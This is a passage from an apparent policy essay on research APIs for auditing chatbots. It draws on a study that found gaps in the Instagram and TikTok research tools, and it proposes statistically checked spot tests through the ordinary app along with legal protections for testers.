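The strongest reason for caution comes from social media, where companies already provide research APIs. Bekavac and Mayer invented two users interested in politics and recorded what Instagram and TikTok showed them, one before the 2024 US election and the other before the 2025 German election. They collected more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours of automated swiping, then looked for the same posts through the companies' research tools.

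Researchers could reportedly retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For available posts, the tools supplied 17% of the data fields that TikTok sent to a user's browser and 42% of those that Instagram sent.

The headline Instagram figure matches a calculation based on Meta's old rule, which limited full access to accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta later lowered the threshold to 1,000 and then, in November 2025, to 100. The latest threshold would exclude only 2.5% of the posts in the sample, though other restrictions still apply.

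Up to 23% of the posts had disappeared from TikTok itself within weeks, so deletions may explain most of the missing quarter. Deletions could still bias research, because only 54% of the political posts remained online at the last check, compared with 79% of the others. The figures for data fields are weaker evidence, because the TikTok figure comes from an earlier comparison in 2023 and the Instagram figure from a single post.

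The study therefore shows that a company can leave out a great deal under rules it writes and changes itself, but it doesn't show that Meta still hides half of Instagram from researchers. Bekavac and Mayer describe three ways this happens, each of which could have a counterpart in a chatbot's research API.

| How data goes missing | On social media | Possible counterpart for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
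| The company narrows the scope | TikTok's research API omits posts by users under 18 | Researchers can't test teen accounts |
| It strips out context | Instagram's omits fields that seem to record warnings or reduced distribution | The answer arrives without any sign that a filter replaced it |
| It restricts use | Meta allows 1,000 queries in seven days | Researchers can't send enough prompts to find rare failures |

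The third restriction would hurt chatbot research more than research on Meta posts, because a prompt gets only one answer, while a query to Meta can return many posts. At 1,000 prompts a week, the 7,290 prompts that Wang and colleagues planned for each system would take more than seven weeks. Their browser software could send them in about six days.

These problems do not rule out the proposal by Pu and colleagues. A chatbot API that generates fresh answers would not lose old posts to deletion, and an imperfect official API may still be better than a model API that omits the product's layers. But researchers found the gaps on Instagram and TikTok only because they could also look at what users saw. If a law created a research API but let companies block testers from using the ordinary product, researchers could no longer check the API's results against what users see.

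### Spot tests through the ordinary screen

A tester can check whether results from a research API carry over to the product by sending some of the same prompts through both and comparing the answers. The tester can then run most of the study through the API, which is faster.

1. Draw some prompts at random from the main study. Add others designed to set off the layers most likely to be missing, such as filters, web search and memory.
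2. Enter them in the ordinary app during the same hours, from accounts that the company can't connect with the study. If the terms forbid automation, people can type them.
3. Send every prompt at least twice by each route.
4. Have graders mark the answers without knowing the route.
5. Repeat the check during the study, and whenever the company announces a change.

The repeated prompts make it possible to separate chance from a real difference. Suppose a prompt fails with probability *f* through the research API and *g* in the app. Two answers by the API get the same grade with probability *f*² + (1 − *f*)², and the formula for the app is the same with *g*. An API answer and an app answer agree with probability *fg* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*). If the tester averages the two same-route figures and subtracts the agreement between routes, everything cancels except one term:

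average same-route agreement − agreement between routes = (*f* − *g*)²

Suppose a prompt fails 10% of the time through the API and 30% of the time in the app. Two API runs will agree (both pass or both fail) 82% of the time, and two app runs 58% of the time, for an average of 70%. An API run and an app run will agree 66% of the time. The four-point gap is the square of the difference between the failure rates, 0.2. If both routes lead to the same system, the expected gap is zero, however erratic the answers are.

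Averaged over many prompts, this measure can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the overall failure rates, because the API may do better than the app on some prompts and worse on others, leaving the totals equal. The measure is poor at detecting small differences, since a five-point difference in failure rates produces a shortfall of only a quarter of a point. Comparing the overall failure rates is more sensitive to a small shift in one direction, but may still take hundreds of answers per route.

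Random prompts also miss layers that rarely take effect. If the research API lacks a filter that would affect 2% of prompts, a tester needs about 150 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt. A few dozen prompts written to trigger the filter would usually be a better test. Even if the research API's responses closely match the deployed chatbot's, the match is evidence only for similar prompts and accounts. Spot tests from adult accounts can't confirm that the API reproduces the teen version.

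A mismatch doesn't prove that the company is cheating, since it may have updated its app a few days before its research API. Brundage and colleagues use the term *configuration drift* for changes to filters, routing, tools or other settings that make an earlier audit out of date even though the model is the same. They recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. They also suggest that auditors with deeper access develop statistical signatures to confirm that the model they audited is the one the public uses. This would help with the checkpoint problem, but a matching model could still have different instructions or filters around it.

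A law that requires companies to provide a research API should therefore also permit spot tests and protect testers from account bans and lawsuits. It should also require companies to list what the API leaves out and record every change to it. Regulators could do some of the checking themselves. EU product-safety law already lets market surveillance authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act gives the AI Office those powers when the same company makes both the model and the product. For a chatbot, regulators could do the equivalent by opening an ordinary account without revealing who they are.
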